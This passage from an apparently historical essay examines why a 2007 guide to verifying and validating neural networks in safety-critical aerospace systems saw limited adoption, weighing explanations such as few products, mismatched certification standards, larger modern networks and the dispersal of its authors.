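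The proposal to rebuild a network as a readable model has the same aim as ISR's rule extraction. Redman and colleagues warn that the readable version may perform less well, but they present it as a way for developers to gain insight. They do not cite ISR's earlier method.

Their footnotes cite a 2017 introduction to machine learning by Aurélien Géron for the qualities of a good data set, and credit the diagram of a safety monitor and backup to a 2018 conference paper on unpiloted aircraft. These citations are good evidence of independent work on those subjects. The other similarities are little evidence either way, because anyone who trains a network has to choose data, a structure and a stopping point, and the 2002 NASA report had already covered all three.

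The same caution applies to other recent documents, because overlap with the subjects of the 2007 book would not by itself show that the groups behind them had used it. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), from the body that writes standards for European space projects, gives guidelines on preparing and validating data, training, testing, and enclosing a model in a "safety cage". The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook also covers data and testing. The ISO/IEC draft on verifying and validating AI was still unfinished in October 2025. In aviation, SAE's G-34 committee took on writing standards jointly with a European working group.

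### Few aircraft to use it on

The best-supported explanation for the guidance's limited uptake is that few engineers had a product to use it on. In 2020, Redman and colleagues wrote that the aerospace industry was only beginning to investigate AI, and that existing tools and processes could not be used to certify a safety-critical system containing this kind of AI. A V&V engineer at an aircraft company in 2007 would rarely have needed a handbook on the subject.

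The industry group also concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that finish learning before they enter service. ISR's work was most distinctive for networks that keep learning in service, such as the DCS and the second-generation IFCS network, and these would not qualify. The first products would have no use for stability proofs or monitors for online learning, but they could still use a monitor that switches to a conventional backup.

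The guidance also had possible markets outside aviation. Zhang and Li note that engineers had used neural networks in industrial process control two decades earlier, and that US regulators approved an AI-powered insulin device in 2017. But they report that IEC 61508, a major international standard for safety-related electronic systems, did not recommend AI. A company outside aviation might therefore have had a network to check but a strong reason not to use it for safety functions.

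### A supplement to the wrong standard for airliners

The choice of IEEE 1012 probably also limited the audience. It suited NASA's IV&V Facility, but civil aircraft developers use ARP4754A for systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Redman and colleagues built their proposals around these documents and did not mention IEEE 1012.

An applicant for certification has to satisfy the objectives that the authorities accept. DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements down to the code and show that the code has no unintended functions. A neural network makes both difficult, and an applicant could not have learned how to persuade the FAA from a cross-reference to IEEE 1012. The evidence for this explanation is good for civil aviation, although nobody seems to have given it as a reason for not using the book.

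The preferred form of evidence was changing too. The FAA had started work on a less prescriptive approach called the Overarching Properties. An applicant would argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the product behaves as intended, and that anything extra in the product is harmless. A related European project concluded that a safety case might be the best way to support such an approach. In its handbook, NASA now asks for a safety case as well.

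### Larger networks

Pullum attributes the gap between the old books and present needs to deep learning, and the size of modern networks supports this explanation. Even a very small image of 28 × 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs. Dividing each input into ten bands, as in the earlier coverage check, would give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and no data set could fill a noticeable share of them. The invented network has ten hidden neurons, but Redman and colleagues mention a network for a simple image task with 630,016 neurons of a common type, too many for anyone to review one by one.

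Deep learning is a weaker explanation for the neglect of small networks, because they did not disappear. Redman and colleagues describe networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. The largest of the F-15's pre-trained networks also had five inputs, so the older checks on ranges, gaps and scaling would still be practical. Researchers also verified safety properties of these networks with a formal method, which gives stronger evidence than most of ISR's methods could.

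In 2012 Pullum co-wrote a paper on verifying adaptive systems. From 2016 onwards, most of the papers she lists concern machine learning, and several deal with attacks on image recognition or natural changes that make it fail.

### The loss of the original team

By 2007 Pullum and Darrah worked for different organisations, neither of them ISR. Darrah later supervised Elsarrar's work on the DCS, so at least one line of the research continued. Casdorph apparently later helped write NASA's framework. There is no good evidence on whether ISR closed, merged with another organisation or moved to other work.

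A dispersed team would have found it harder to promote the guidance, train engineers or revise it when IEEE 1012 changed. In 2025, Pullum still cited the 2007 edition of the guidance. The team's dispersal is well documented, but its effect on adoption is a reasonable guess.

Because NASA owns its handbook, the agency can add advice on a new kind of AI without waiting for a publisher. NASA (2026) describes the handbook as an openly accessible wiki that NASA updates continuously and that keeps several versions side by side.

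The price may also have limited adoption, since Wiley and the IEEE Computer Society sold the guidance as a commercial book, but there is no direct evidence that it put anyone off. Companies that build safety-critical systems already pay for standards, and a 134-page handbook would cost very little compared with a flight test. The price could have been a bigger obstacle for students and small research groups, who might otherwise have tried the methods and published the results.
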